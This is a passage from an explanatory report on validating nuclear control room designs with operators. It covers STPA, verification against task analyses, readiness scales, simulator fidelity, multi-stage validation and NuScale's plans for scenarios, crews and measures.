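- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The crew might shut the pump off before the level has recovered, or leave it on until the steam generator overfills.

Finally, the analyst asks why a sensible controller would do each of these things. The cause may be a broken part, or it may be missing or delayed feedback that gives the operator a false picture of the plant. Before the Three Mile Island accident, an analyst who asked why a crew might cut back the emergency cooling water too soon could have noticed that the control room had no direct measurement of the water in the reactor, though this is easy to say with hindsight.

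Thomas makes a related criticism of function hierarchies in *STPA Introduction* (2024). He shows an aircraft hierarchy with a function missing and points out that breaking functions down into smaller ones does not help anyone notice the gap. In NUREG-0711, the NRC also asks what feedback an operator needs and how the crew will know when a function can stop, so a careful task analyst would find some of the same problems, but STPA makes the analyst ask about every command.

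The NRC tried STPA by teaching it to about 60 of its staff in a series of seminars and workshops, where they practised it on a variety of systems. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, report that participants found real flaws in instrumentation and control designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This is good evidence that STPA can find such flaws. It does not show how often STPA would miss flaws that the other methods catch, because these were training sessions rather than a controlled comparison, and their leader had co-written the STPA handbook. Participants worried that the results would depend on the analyst's skill, but they also saw a use for STPA in choosing test cases for validation.

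For the backup start of auxiliary feedwater, the two methods together might give the following interfaces and tests.

| Interface | Possible problem | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Low-water signal to auxiliary pump | The pump does not start | Technicians send a false low-water signal and see whether the pump starts |
| Alarm to operator | The operator misses it among other alarms | Operators respond to a burst of alarms in a simulator |
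| Flow gauge to operator | The gauge reflects the pump's status instead of the flow | Technicians shut a valve with the pump running and check that the gauge falls to zero |
| Operator to start switch | The operator uses the wrong switch | Operators find and use the switch on a mock-up, against the clock |
| Procedure to operator | The procedure and the panel use different names | An operator walks through each step at the panel |
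| Control room to auxiliary operator | The message is late or names the wrong pump | Staff time a drill from the call to the start of the pump |

### Checking an interface against tasks and guidelines

Reviewers can test some of these interfaces without operators. They begin with an inventory of the displays and controls that people would use in the planned validation scenarios, and check that it matches the current design.

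In what the NRC calls task support verification, reviewers compare the inventory with the task analysis. They record a human engineering discrepancy if the operator needs a flow gauge and there isn't one, or if the gauge is too coarse for the task. They also record one for a display that no task requires, because it adds clutter and can distract people. But they must be careful before recommending its removal, since the task analyst may have forgotten the task it serves.

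Design verification compares the same inventory with guidelines on what people can easily see, reach and understand. Applicants usually write a style guide for their own plant, with rules specific enough to check, such as "Priority 1 alarms are shown in red." If they have none, they can select from the NRC's general guidelines. A feature passes only if every instance of it complies. If reviewers find one display with a badly chosen format, they look for the same mistake on others. Ranking and resolving the discrepancies is a separate, later step.

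A flow gauge with tiny numerals passes task support verification but fails design verification. A large, clear gauge that shows the wrong quantity does the opposite, provided that the task analysis specified the right quantity. Verification can show that a design meets the needs listed in the task analysis, but not that the list is right. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island, for example, was probably easy enough to read, and it would also have passed task support verification if an analyst had written that the operator needed "a valve indicator". It would have failed only if the analyst had asked for the valve's actual position, which American rules have required since the accident.

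### Trying out parts of the design with operators

Operators can reveal needs that the analyst missed, even before the design is complete. In a usability trial, people try out an interface while observers record errors, delays and complaints. A part-task trial covers one piece of the job on its own, such as starting a pump or finding a screen. A mock-up or a simple simulation may be enough for either kind of trial.

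The NRC distinguishes tests that compare options from tests of how well people perform with a design. To choose between a mouse and a touch screen, designers might measure how long operators take with each and how tired they get. The length of the trial can affect the choice, since touch screens could do well for ten minutes but badly over a whole shift. The NRC wants applicants to settle questions like this during design, because changes are much harder to make during verification and validation.

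Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, argue that the nuclear industry has put too much effort into the final test. They point out that NUREG-0711 covers verification and validation in detail but deals with tests during design in about two pages. They also think early tests can use less rigorous data, because the purpose is to improve the design and not yet to prove that it is safe. By 2015, the US government's Idaho National Laboratory had run nine simulator studies in which licensed reactor operators tried new digital interfaces for existing plants.

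### The digital turbine controls

One of the laboratory's projects concerned the controls for a plant's main turbine. The old analogue system positioned 16 valves that admit steam to the turbine and 4 that let steam bypass it. The utility was replacing it with a digital system that had three new screens in the control room and automated more of the work, including routine valve tests. The plant did not class the turbine controls as a safety system, but a mistake with them could shut down the turbine and then the reactor.

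*Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018) describes the final test before installation. Designers had already used expert reviews and trials with operators. The final test applied the methods of integrated system validation to one subsystem, on a small scale. Two researchers from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, who had no part in the design, led the test and made the final decisions. People from the laboratory and the utility who knew the system helped them.

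Two control room supervisors and two reactor operators, all trained on the new controls, spent about two days in the utility's simulator working through 11 scenarios. Starting a turbine can take hours, much of it uneventful, so the researchers used short scenarios that began at the stages where the new controls mattered, such as warming the turbine, bringing it up to speed or testing its valves. They divided the four into two teams and had both teams do two of the scenarios to get some idea of how much people differed.

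Observers rated how well the operators met specific goals on a scale from 1 to 6. After each scenario, the operators rated their own workload and situation awareness and then discussed the scenario in an interview. The researchers set thresholds for flagging a possible discrepancy, such as an observer's score of 2 or less on a top-priority item, or a workload rating in the worst quarter of the scale. But they relied mainly on interviews and observation, because the early simulation of the new system could not reproduce some of the malfunctions.

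The operators achieved their main objectives, and the researchers found no problem serious enough to stop the installation. Some tasks had clearly improved. In the test of the turbine's protection against excessive speed, for example, the information was now together on the screens instead of spread around the room. But the researchers also found more than 20 lesser problems with the screens, the procedures and the operators' familiarity with the system, including these:

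- Operators could easily double-click the trackpad by accident and send a command they did not intend.
- A button for closing all the valves, which stops the turbine, was greyed out and did not work.
- A graph with the label "Bypass Valve Position" actually showed how far the system was asking the valves to open.
- The procedures identified screens by number, while the screens themselves had names.
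- Operators skipped the first step of one procedure because they did not know where to find the light it mentioned.

The graph repeats the design mistake made with the relief valve light at Three Mile Island, nearly 40 years later and in a much less dangerous setting. A reviewer at a desk could in principle have found the graph's flaw and the mismatched screen names, while the accidental double-clicks were more likely to show up when people used the equipment. Earlier reviews and trials had either missed these problems or left them uncorrected.

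Braarud and colleagues suggested renaming the graph, disabling the double-click, adding notes to the procedures and giving operators laptops to practise on. These were only proposals, and the plant decided what to do about each problem after the test. Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2019), in *A graded approach to the human factors validation of turbine control system*, describe the use of the approach at four reactors on three Duke Energy sites. They write that managers there found the discrepancies relevant and dealt with them satisfactorily. This supports the claim that the tests found real problems, but the managers had no way of knowing how many the tests missed.

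With four participants, the study could easily have missed a mistake that one operator in ten would make. If each independently had a 10% chance of making it, the chance that none did would be about 66% (0.9⁴). Some of the difficulties may also have been temporary, since the operators got noticeably better at finding screens over the two days.

### What tests of the parts leave out

The operators in the turbine study knew they were testing the turbine controls, so they had good reason to look at the turbine first when something went wrong. In a working control room, the same symptom could come from many other systems, and the crew would have to decide which one to investigate. The 737 MAX pilots faced this problem when they had to pick out one failure among several alerts.

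The NRC warns that a modification may also change how well people perform other functions. For example, if a new screen requires more attention during a turbine start, operators have less for the reactor, and a trial that measures only the turbine task would not detect this.

Time limits have the same weakness. Suppose an operator takes 7 minutes to start the auxiliary pump in a part-task trial, with 20 minutes available. Two other jobs take 7 minutes each and have the same limit, so each of the three passes with 13 minutes to spare. But if a single event requires all three, and one operator does them in turn, the last is finished after 21 minutes, a minute too late. A crew could avoid this by sharing the work, provided the supervisor notices the problem early enough and someone else is free.

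## How does low-fidelity integration differ from full validation?

Low-fidelity integration means joining parts of a system, with people where possible, in a simplified setting. For example, operators can try out a new control panel using a foam-board model or a drawing years before anyone builds the control room, and engineers can wire a few components together on a bench to see whether they work as a group. A full validation tests the complete design near the end of a project. The two also differ in who takes part, how realistic the setting is, and how much anyone can conclude from a successful test.

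### The technology readiness scale

Engineers often describe a project's progress using technology readiness levels. These run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in real missions. The idea goes back to NASA's Apollo programme, and a 1989 paper formally defined the levels.

In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, integration starts at level 4. At level 3, researchers may still be studying the elements of a technology separately. At level 4, engineers build and operate a "low fidelity" breadboard, an experimental assembly of parts, to demonstrate basic functions. John Mankins of NASA gave an example in a 1995 white paper, which the National Academies later reprinted. To test a new method of controlling an aircraft, engineers might run the control software on a computer, connect it to real gyroscopes on a bench and feed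 it simulated signals from the vehicle. This can show that the pieces work together, but it doesn't involve an aircraft or a pilot.

In the US Department of Defense (DoD) definitions, fidelity increases significantly at level 5, where the components work with "reasonably realistic supporting elements" in a simulated environment. At level 6, engineers test a representative prototype in an environment like the real one. The prototype moves to the operational environment at level 7, and the completed system has to pass its final tests at level 8.

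For the auxiliary water line described earlier, a level 4 test might connect the switch, motor and lamp to a small valve on a bench. At level 5, engineers might use the real valve at full pressure, with a computer supplying the plant's signals. Testing a prototype of the whole line in a test loop would be level 6, and testing the finished line in the plant would be level 8.

None of these definitions requires an operator. Salazar, See and colleagues point out in *Understanding Human Readiness Levels* that the scale does not address the interactions between technology and people, so a technology can be technically mature but not ready for people to use. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island worked as designed in an operating plant, which is the sort of evidence that earns a high rating, but the crew misread it. People usually run the system at levels 7 to 9, but engineers can award those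 levels without measuring how well those people perform.

The scale is also a poor guide to integration, even between machines. Engineers usually apply it to one technology at a time, and two mature technologies may not work together. The National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024) records a workshop on whether the US Army should rate integration separately. Brian Sauser, who helped create such a scale, said integration requires parts to connect, influence each other and be compatible. Steven Hirshorn, chief engineer of NASA's aeronautics directorate, counted 41 readiness scales in use and thought the true number could be ten times higher. He advised managers to treat a technology rating as a description of risk instead of a pass mark.

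### Readiness for the people who will use it

At Sandia National Laboratories, See and Morris were exploring a separate readiness scale for people, which became an American national standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021. The January draft of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) matches the scale's nine levels one for one with those of the technology readiness scale.

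| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers observe basic principles | Researchers observe basic human abilities, limits and behaviour |
| 2 | They formulate a use for the technology | Specialists define concepts and guidelines for its users |
| 3 | Experiments or analysis support the critical functions | Specialists set requirements for supporting users |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | Models, part-task tests and simple mock-ups help designers compare options |
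| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Users try prototypes in realistic simulations of part of the job |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | High-fidelity simulations bring the design for users close to its final form |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operational environment | Representative users test the final development system there |
| 8 | The completed system passes its final tests | Representative users validate the completed system |
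| 9 | The system succeeds in real missions | Specialists monitor how people and the system perform in service |

Participants must become more like the intended users as the equipment becomes more realistic. At level 4 they may be students, colleagues or retired experts. By level 5 they must be independent of the design team and more similar to the intended users, and by level 6 they must fully represent those users and face emergencies as well as routine work. Level 8 is the last chance to fix a problem before the system goes into service.

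The risk to a project grows as human readiness falls behind the readiness of the technology. If a control system is at technology level 5, the draft rates the risk as moderate when human readiness is at level 4, high at level 3, and very high below that. Once the technology reaches level 6, a gap of one level is a high risk and a gap of two is very high. The committee's reason is that engineers largely freeze the design at level 7. If the team then finds that operators misread a display, it can pay for an expensive change or try to train them to work around the problem.

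Human readiness may safely be one or two levels ahead of technology readiness early in a project, because software designers can test sketches of their screens with users before they have written the program. But it can't reach level 7 without working equipment. All these risk ratings seem sensible, but the committee justifies them by reasoning about when designs freeze and gives no data from past projects on how much harm a gap of one or two levels has done.

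Early evidence for the scale itself was limited too. Salazar and colleagues describe a working group of nearly 30 specialists who applied a version with 74 yes-or-no questions to past projects. For each project, they looked for the first question that would have revealed a known problem, such as the poor ergonomics of a Coast Guard craft. This is a reasonable check for gaps in the questions. But group members chose cases whose outcomes they knew, and the group was also developing the scale, so the exercise is weak evidence that an ordinary project team would notice a problem that has not yet caused trouble.

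In August 2025 the US Defense Department adopted the standard for the scale, as its research and engineering office announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). Chris DeLuca, the department's director of specialty engineering, said it had previously had no way to quantify how well a project had integrated its users, which he called "a critical gap". According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, Congress had required both the department and the Federal Aviation Administration to review the scale, and the aviation agency is now deciding how to use it. Pam Savage-Knepshield, a human factors engineer, has applied it to four software programs for commanding Army artillery. She considers it a safeguard for soldiers, though nobody appears to have compared these programs with similar ones that didn't use it. The standard is due for its five-year review in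 2026, and See, who chaired the committee that wrote it, has been collecting suggestions from users.

### Seven kinds of fidelity

"Low fidelity" and "high fidelity" are rough labels, because a testbed can be realistic in one way and crude in another. O'Hara and colleagues separate seven dimensions:

- *Interface completeness* is how much of the control room is present, from a single panel to the entire room.
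- *Physical fidelity* is how closely the equipment matches the real thing in form, appearance and layout. If the flow gauge will be across the room in the plant, it should be across the room in the test.
- *Functional fidelity* is whether the controls and displays work as they will in the plant, including their different modes and the feedback they give.
- *Data completeness* is how many of the plant's systems supply information to the displays.
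- *Data content fidelity* is whether the values are right for this plant, for example whether the gauge shows the flow that one auxiliary pump would really produce.
- *Data dynamics fidelity* is whether the values change as they would in the plant, with the same delays.
- *Environmental fidelity* covers conditions that affect people's work, such as noise, lighting, temperature and humidity.

O'Hara and colleagues want high fidelity on all seven for the main control room in an integrated system validation. A testbed with only the equipment needed for the planned scenarios may be good enough during development, but they consider it unacceptable for the final test. If the unused screens are missing, an operator can't open the wrong one, waste time searching among them or be distracted by their alarms. Leaving out equipment can also make the rest respond too quickly, since a computer updating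 every display in the room may be slower than one updating a single panel.

Typical testbeds of four kinds compare as follows, although a good mock-up can beat a poor simulator on some points.

| | Paper walkthrough | Static mock-up | Part-task simulator | Full-scope simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface completeness | Items named in the procedure | One panel or the whole room | One panel or system | The whole control room |
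| Physical fidelity | Very low | Can be high for size and layout | High for the part present | High |
| Functional fidelity | None | Little or none | High for the part present | High |
| Data completeness | Values written on a sheet | Printed examples | One system | All systems the room monitors |
| Data content | Invented or calculated | Fixed examples | Accurate for one system, if the model is good | Accurate for this plant |
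| Data dynamics | None | Low | Good for one system | High |
| Environment | Usually an office | Usually a workshop or office | Usually a laboratory | Control room lighting and noise |
| Question it can answer | Are the steps in a workable order, and does the equipment they name exist? | Can operators see, reach and find what they need? | Can an operator do this task correctly and in time? | Can a crew keep the plant safe when several jobs compete for attention? |

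For a full-scope simulator, O'Hara and colleagues suggest starting from the American standard for training simulators and making it stricter where necessary. The simulator must model the design under test instead of a similar plant, and be able to produce the malfunctions that matter for that design. Testers should check the simulator against all seven dimensions before they use it.

Tests of work outside the control room may need less fidelity. If an auxiliary operator has to do something complicated and urgent at a panel out in the plant, testers should consider a simulation or mock-up with the heat, noise and protective clothing of the real job. If the operator only has to turn one key switch, testers can estimate how long it takes to receive the message, walk to the panel, unlock it, turn the switch and report back, then build that delay into the simulator.

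A low-fidelity model can be enough to answer some questions. *Human-in-the-Loop Evaluations* (Silva-Martinez, Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes how NASA develops spacecraft cabins. Even its low-fidelity mock-ups are full size and have accurate dimensions, although the walls may be foam board and the displays printed pictures. Astronauts can use them to check whether they can reach a control or whether an open hatch gets in the way. A working screen would add little to either test, but without one the mock-up can't show whether a display responds quickly enough in an emergency.

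The seven dimensions also apply only to the testbed. The people and events in a test have to be realistic as well, and the events in Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX were not realistic enough.

### Design tests and validations

The same simulator, operators and scenarios can serve for a design test or for a validation. *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019), from the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, explains the distinction. Designers run a design test to help them decide something, such as which of two ways of moving between screens works better. They can keep it informal and change the design as soon as they see a problem. In a validation, a team with some independence from the designers fixes the criteria in advance and judges whether the design meets them. The team also keeps formal records, since a regulator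 may rely on the result.

Suppose operators take 6 seconds to find the flow gauge in one layout and 9 seconds in another. A design team would choose the first layout, but a validation team with a 5-second limit would fail both.

Validators generally describe the problems they find and leave the designers to solve them. If validators proposed the solutions, they could end up judging their own ideas in the next test. Not every team follows this practice; the turbine researchers, for example, suggested fixes.

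NASA makes a similar distinction. Silva-Martinez and colleagues describe informal evaluations in which a few engineers, experts or astronauts work through part of a task and give comments. A formal test follows a script, has a minimum number of participants (typically 5 or 10), and also measures response times, errors and workload. They call the formal tests near the end of a project "verification" because these confirm that the design meets its requirements. But the tests are also meant to show that the crew can carry out the mission, which the nuclear industry would call validation.

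### Validation in stages

Nuclear projects had run early trials before their final validation for years, under names such as "phased", "stepwise" and "preliminary" validation. At a workshop in 2015, many specialists thought this approach was among the most promising ways to gain reasonable confidence in a control room, but nobody had formally defined it. NEA set up a nine-member group to do so, and the group settled on the name multi-stage validation, with three defining characteristics:

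- It is a series of validation activities, each with its own objectives, methods and results.
- Each activity provides information that helps to determine whether the system can do its job in a specified environment.
- The activities form stages, so that people can meaningfully combine or compare the results, within and across stages, to support interim or final conclusions.

Running several tests at once or repeating the same test does not meet the definition. A stage usually corresponds to a period when the design stays more or less the same. NEA gives an example with four stages. For a new alarm system, operators might first try the concept on a mock-up, then use a working version in a simulator without the rest of the new control room. Next, a crew would use it in the complete room as part of the integrated system validation. Once the plant was running, its owner would monitor whether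 the alarms still worked as well as they had in the tests.

The stages need not be equally strict. NEA's group thought the cost of applying final-validation controls to every early trial would be hard to justify when the design might still change a great deal. An early validation team might therefore include some of the designers. This saves money but weakens the evidence, because designers may not notice faults in their own work. NEA acknowledges that few organisations could afford a fully independent team from the first concept to the final test.

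A project at the Bruce A plant in Canada used a simple version of the approach for a secondary control area, according to NEA's summary of a 2004 paper by Berntson and colleagues. The team began with a tabletop exercise to find early design problems. It then walked through the procedures at a table to check that they fitted the equipment, and finished with a full operational trial of the final design and procedures.

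### Can testers add up the results?

The characteristic about combining results caused the most dispute. NEA's first draft said that the stages should allow people to combine "data". At a three-day workshop in San Francisco in June 2018, independent experts questioned whether anyone could do this across stages in a technically sound way. The group agreed that raw data from different stages were unlikely to be comparable, and changed the word to "results", meaning the conclusions of each stage.

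An invented example shows why the experts were worried. Suppose 2 of 20 operators overlook the flow gauge on a static mock-up, and 4 of 10 overlook it in a simulator with alarms sounding. Pooling the data gives an error rate of 6 out of 30, or 20%, although the rate was 10% on the mock-up and 40% in the simulator. If the testers had run 100 people on the mock-up and 10% had overlooked the gauge, the pooled rate would be 14 out of 110, or about 13%, and the design would look better only because more people had taken the easier test.

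The mock-up suggests that most people can find the gauge when they have nothing else to do, and the simulator shows that this is not enough when alarms compete for their attention. Given both results, the designers can move the gauge and test in the next stage whether that worked.

Experts also disagreed about where validation begins and ends. Some thought that checks during planning were verification and had little value as validation. Others feared that if validation continued during operation, nobody would know when a system counted as validated. The group removed the planning stages from its example but kept operation, because most participants saw some value in comparing the plant's performance with predictions from the tests.

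This still left the problem of how to combine conclusions. Laarni, Savioja and colleagues had already raised it in *Pre-validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Design* (2011), after early tests of control room designs for a Finnish plant, calling it one of the most interesting open questions about such tests. NEA suggests using the Systems Usability Case, a method that Koskinen and colleagues published in 2017. Before testing begins, the team divides its overall goal into smaller ones and sets a criterion for each. One goal is that operators can bring the reactor to a safe state when the main control room is unusable. The criterion is that the water leaving the core is cooler than 140°C, and the test might simulate a fire that forces the crew out of the room.

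After each test, the team records whether the design met the criterion and writes an argument connecting the evidence to the goal. Several tests from different stages may be relevant to one goal. The team keeps failures on record even after the designers have fixed them. A regulator can then see which conclusions depend on a mock-up and which on a full simulator. People still have to judge how much weight to give evidence from a mock-up, but the method requires them to explain their judgement.

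### The Korean APR1400 control room

The control room of the APR1400, a Korean reactor design, went through a long series of tests. It is computerised, so designers needed to know whether operators could work with it at least as well as with conventional panels. NEA's account of the tests comes from a 2006 paper by Shin, Moon and Kim.

The first stage, in 1998, combined a verification with a preliminary validation while the design was in development. The team wanted to establish that the new control room had no flaw serious enough to stop the project, to record any human engineering discrepancies, and to compare the new interface with a conventional one.

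The second stage ran from 2000 to 2003 and included five preliminary validations. The first contained five concept tests, mainly to show that the basic approach to each part of the interface was sound. The next three examined whether the parts together supported safe operation. The fifth dealt with questions from the regulator, which was reviewing the design for certification. In each round, the team could also check that its earlier changes had worked and had not created new problems.

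The third stage was planned for 2007 to 2010, during construction. It included two more preliminary validations, which were to cover power production as well as safety. They also had to show that the interface of the digital control equipment chosen for the plant was basically adequate, which the successful tests in 2003 could not show for any equipment chosen later. The stage was to end with a final verification and validation to support the operating licence. Shin and colleagues were writing in 2006, so the tests themselves may have gone differently.

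Shin and colleagues believed that the early stages gave the designers more time to deal with problems and increased confidence in the features they chose. They also thought that the team improved its test methods and simulator along the way, and that the tests helped show the design to the regulator and others. These benefits are plausible, particularly the extra time, since almost a decade separated the first trial from the start of the construction stage. But NEA's summary doesn't include the number or severity of the discrepancies at each stage. Without those figures, or a comparable project that relied on a single final test, it is hard to tell how much the seven numbered validations after 1998 improved the control room.

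### How much can early tests replace?

The usual argument for testing early is that changes are cheaper then. The draft human readiness standard cites two books from the 1990s, one of them a software engineering textbook, for the claim that a change can cost up to 60 to 100 times more once the design is final. The ratio could be quite different for a modern control room, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on it.

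In an invented example, a programme of early tests costs 200 units and finds 10 problems that would otherwise appear in the final validation. Fixing each one early costs 1 unit. If each would cost 60 units to fix late, early testing saves 10 × (60 − 1) = 590 units, for a net gain of 390. If each would cost only 10, it saves 90 and the programme loses 110. The programme breaks even when a late fix costs 21 times as much as an early one. NEA leaves the matter open, but expects staged validation to spread only if its supporters can show savings elsewhere in the project.

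The delay from a design change can matter more than its cost. Silva-Martinez and colleagues warn that if a spacecraft design fails a test on the flight model, there may be no time in the schedule to fix it and test again. They recommend running the formal tests on a high-fidelity mock-up before production, while the design team can still change the flight model.

Early tests can also reveal problems that a full validation would hide, because a crew in a complete control room can make up for a poor alarm system by watching other displays. If operators have only the alarm system to work with, its weaknesses are easier to see. Early tests also let a team cover more situations than would fit in the final validation, and discard measures that turn out to be insensitive or hard to use.

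However, the design keeps changing, and after each change somebody has to decide whether the old result still holds. Engineers may be able to show by analysis that the change doesn't affect performance. The result may also hold because the earlier test was harder than the new situation. For example, if crews finished a task in time with screens that took 5 seconds to load, the result should still hold after an upgrade to 2 seconds, provided nothing else has changed. If neither reason applies, the team has to test again. NEA expects budgets and schedules to make this difficult, and a team short of time may be tempted to call a change minor.

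Like any test of parts, early tests also miss interactions with whatever is left out. NEA lists several things that may have to wait for the integrated test, including the crew's workload, how its members share tasks in demanding situations, and their awareness of the plant as a whole.

For this reason, NEA keeps the integrated system validation even when all the earlier stages have gone well. But it thinks testers can spend less of the final test on parts that have remained stable and performed well, and more on how people use them together. This depends on the earlier evidence being good. For example, if the alarm system had been tried only on a static mock-up with its designers as operators, the final crew would be the first independent people to use it while the plant's readings were changing.

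## How is a full validation with an operating crew carried out?

Before an integrated system validation begins, designers should have corrected the significant problems found during verification, or the crews will spend much of the test rediscovering them. In the United States, the company seeking approval for the design runs the test, and the NRC reviews it. If the company submits its plan beforehand, the plan has to contain the actual scenarios, measures and pass criteria, not just a promise to develop them later. NRC staff may also watch the trials.

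The criteria in NUREG-0711 largely follow the method that O'Hara and colleagues set out in a 1997 report, which gives many of the reasons for them. NuScale's *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024) describes how the company intends to apply the criteria to a newer version of its design, in which one control room serves up to six reactors instead of 12.

### The team, the simulator and the crews

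The people who run the test may work for the same company as the designers, but the NRC says they should never have been part of the design team. NuScale, however, allows members of its design team to join the validation team. It compares this to a plant's training department, which writes and runs its own licensing exams, and it relies on training and group consensus to limit bias. The comparison is not very reassuring, because instructors who run an exam are mainly judging the operators, while designers who run a validation are judging their own work. Group consensus also does little to limit bias if everyone in the group wants the design to pass.

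The team first writes down what the test has to establish, for example that the crew is large enough, that alarms and displays give operators the information they need, that operators finish their tasks in time, and that they notice and recover from their own errors. The test also has to check what the plant's risk assessment assumes about important human actions. If the risk analysts assumed that a crew would diagnose a fault in a certain way within ten minutes, the team needs to see whether crews actually do.

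Next, the team checks the simulator against the seven kinds of fidelity and records anything the simulator can't reproduce. NuScale gives the example of a total loss of AC power, when the real control room would grow warmer and switch to backup lighting.

The crews should resemble the plant's future operators in licences, experience and age. The NRC advises against using people from the design organisation, people who took part in earlier trials, or crews with a good reputation. O'Hara and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that highly experienced, motivated operators "tend to perform well with almost any reasonable system".

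Nobody holds a licence for a plant that does not exist yet, so NuScale plans to recruit former licensed operators, people with naval nuclear experience or technical degrees, and some engineers who know the design, though none from the human factors design team. Using the engineers is questionable because they know more about the design than a training course would teach.

All participants take much the same training as real operators, but they do not practise the test scenarios. They train until their performance stops improving noticeably. Otherwise, a slow response might only mean that the crew was still learning, as some operators in the turbine control study were.

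The NRC asks for tests with minimum, normal and maximum staffing, and with a handover between shifts. With the minimum crew, each person has the most to do and nobody is free to double-check, so these tests are the most likely to reveal a shortage of people. But most shifts will have a normal crew, which divides the work differently and can make different mistakes. For example, two operators may each assume that the other is watching the water level. Extra people can also distract the operators, so NuScale plans at least one scenario with more than the minimum crew to reproduce a busy control room. It does not plan to repeat any scenario with a different crew size, so if the larger crew does badly, it will be hard to tell whether the event or the number of people was responsible.

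There is no formula for the number of crews. O'Hara and colleagues leave it to judgement, but say that a test needs more crews if the plant's behaviour depends heavily on what operators do or if the operators differ a lot from one another. NuScale plans to use at least two crews for each scenario.

### Which events to simulate

Because the team can simulate only a small sample of events, the NRC asks it to vary the condition of the plant, the tasks people do, and the circumstances that make those tasks harder. The sample must include every important human action and every task that the review of earlier plants identified as a problem. One scenario can cover several of these items. For instance, a pump might fail in the middle of the night, with a tired minimum crew and a technician on the phone.

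The sample has to include normal operation, such as starting the plant, shutting it down and changing its power. This is most of what crews do, and a mistake during a routine job can start an accident. Quiet periods also make failures more realistic. Operators in a real plant may watch steady readings for weeks, but in a simulator they know that something is about to go wrong. Reiersen, Baker and Marshall addressed this in a 1988 study of alarms, described by O'Hara and colleagues. Each scenario lasted about four hours. Operators brought a turbine from hot shutdown to 92% power, and faults began only after the second hour. The operators rated the realism quite highly.

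A scenario of that length takes as much simulator time as four one-hour scenarios, so a team can run only a few of them. Including some scenarios in which nothing fails takes less simulator time, and O'Hara and colleagues also recommend it. NuScale plans to vary the amount of normal operation before the first event so that crews cannot learn when to expect it.

Some scenarios have to include failures of the interface itself. The NRC lists the loss of alarms, displays, controls and computer-based procedures, as well as faults in the sensors and the equipment that carries their signals. A crew can work around a broken display only if someone notices the fault, and a frozen screen can look much like a working one that shows a steady plant. If every screen works throughout the test, the team can't learn whether crews would detect such a fault, or whether they could switch to a backup without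 losing track of the plant. NuScale particularly emphasizes these failures because its control room depends so much on digital equipment.

The crews also need to face events that the procedures do not fully cover, because a crew that is good at following procedures may not be good at diagnosing unfamiliar failures. The NRC gives the example of a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water from the reactor leak into the steam side of the plant. Radiation monitors there would normally reveal the leak. If they have failed too, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Procedures may help the crew treat these symptoms, but finding the cause requires someone who understands the plant well enough to work out which combination of failures would produce them.

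O'Hara and colleagues point out that designers have traditionally planned for a single failure, but in practice several often occur together, as they did at Three Mile Island. If a test includes only the accidents the plant was designed for, good results are weaker evidence of how crews would handle anything else.

Some scenarios should invite errors, to test whether people recover from them. For example, O'Hara and colleagues explain that operators may carry out a well-practised response when a new situation looks like a familiar one. Testers can exploit this by creating a fault whose readings resemble those of a more common fault that needs a different response. Changes of pace also cause difficulty. The NRC asks for scenarios in which many signals arrive after a quiet spell, and others in which work suddenly drops off after a long period of high demand.

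The NRC also warns against relying too much on scenarios that are bound to end well, are easy to run, or follow textbook accidents, all of which may tempt a team with a deadline.

### Writing the script

Each scenario needs a script detailed enough for testers to run it the same way with every crew. The script gives the plant's recent history, its exact starting condition and the number of staff. It also specifies when the scenario ends and when each failure happens, which may be at a set time or when a reading reaches a certain value.

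Test staff play the people outside the control room. If an operator phones to ask whether a valve is open, the tester should report only what an auxiliary operator could see at the valve, and only after the time it would take to walk there. Testers prepare answers to likely questions, but crews will always ask some that nobody expected. A hint from the testers could make a poor display look adequate. NuScale tells its simulator staff to answer questions without leading the crew to the diagnosis.

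Crews must not find out about the scenarios in advance. NuScale keeps the scripts in a restricted work area, locks up or destroys printed copies, and tells each crew not to discuss the test with others.

### What the team measures

The measures form a hierarchy, from the state of the plant down to whether an operator can reach a control. Plant measures such as temperature, pressure and water level are at the top, and the simulator records them automatically.

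The next level down measures how people perform their tasks. The testers list in advance what the crew should do, then compare the list with what the crew does. A missing step is an error of omission, and a harmful extra step is an error of commission. The time taken may be enough to assess a simple task, but for a difficult diagnosis the testers also need to record what information people looked for, what they decided and how they checked the result.

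O'Hara and colleagues distinguish the main job of running the plant from the secondary work of using the interface, such as searching for a screen or rearranging displays. The secondary work also includes improvising aids, such as marking a value on a gauge with tape. If several crews do this, the gauge probably lacks something they need.

To measure situation awareness, testers compare what operators believe about the plant with its actual state. NuScale plans to put hidden faults into scenarios to see whether the crew detects them and finds their source, and to have operators rate their own awareness in a questionnaire afterwards. A hidden fault provides objective evidence without interrupting the crew, but it tests only whether they noticed that fault. A questionnaire can cover more, but operators who misunderstand the plant's state may still rate their awareness highly.

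Workload is harder to observe, so testers usually ask operators about it. NuScale will use the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on the demands of a task. It will also record how long operators take to find information and report it to the crew while managing an event, which gives some idea of their spare capacity. Other researchers have tried measuring heart rate, brain activity and blinking. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that ratings and tests of spare capacity were probably more suitable for validation, partly because sensors can be uncomfortable and electrical noise can spoil the signals. However, when people rate a whole scenario afterwards, the beginning and end may influence their ratings more than the middle.

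Physical fit is at the bottom of the hierarchy. Reviewers have already checked the size of the lettering and the height of the controls during verification, so the simulator test concentrates on what happens when people use everything together. For example, video might show that an operator has to turn away from the water-level display to reach a switch.

Each measure needs a criterion, which the NRC says can have one of four bases:

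- A *requirement* comes from engineering analysis, such as the time before the fuel overheats.
- A *benchmark* comes from one existing system that people already accept.
- A *norm* comes from many earlier systems.
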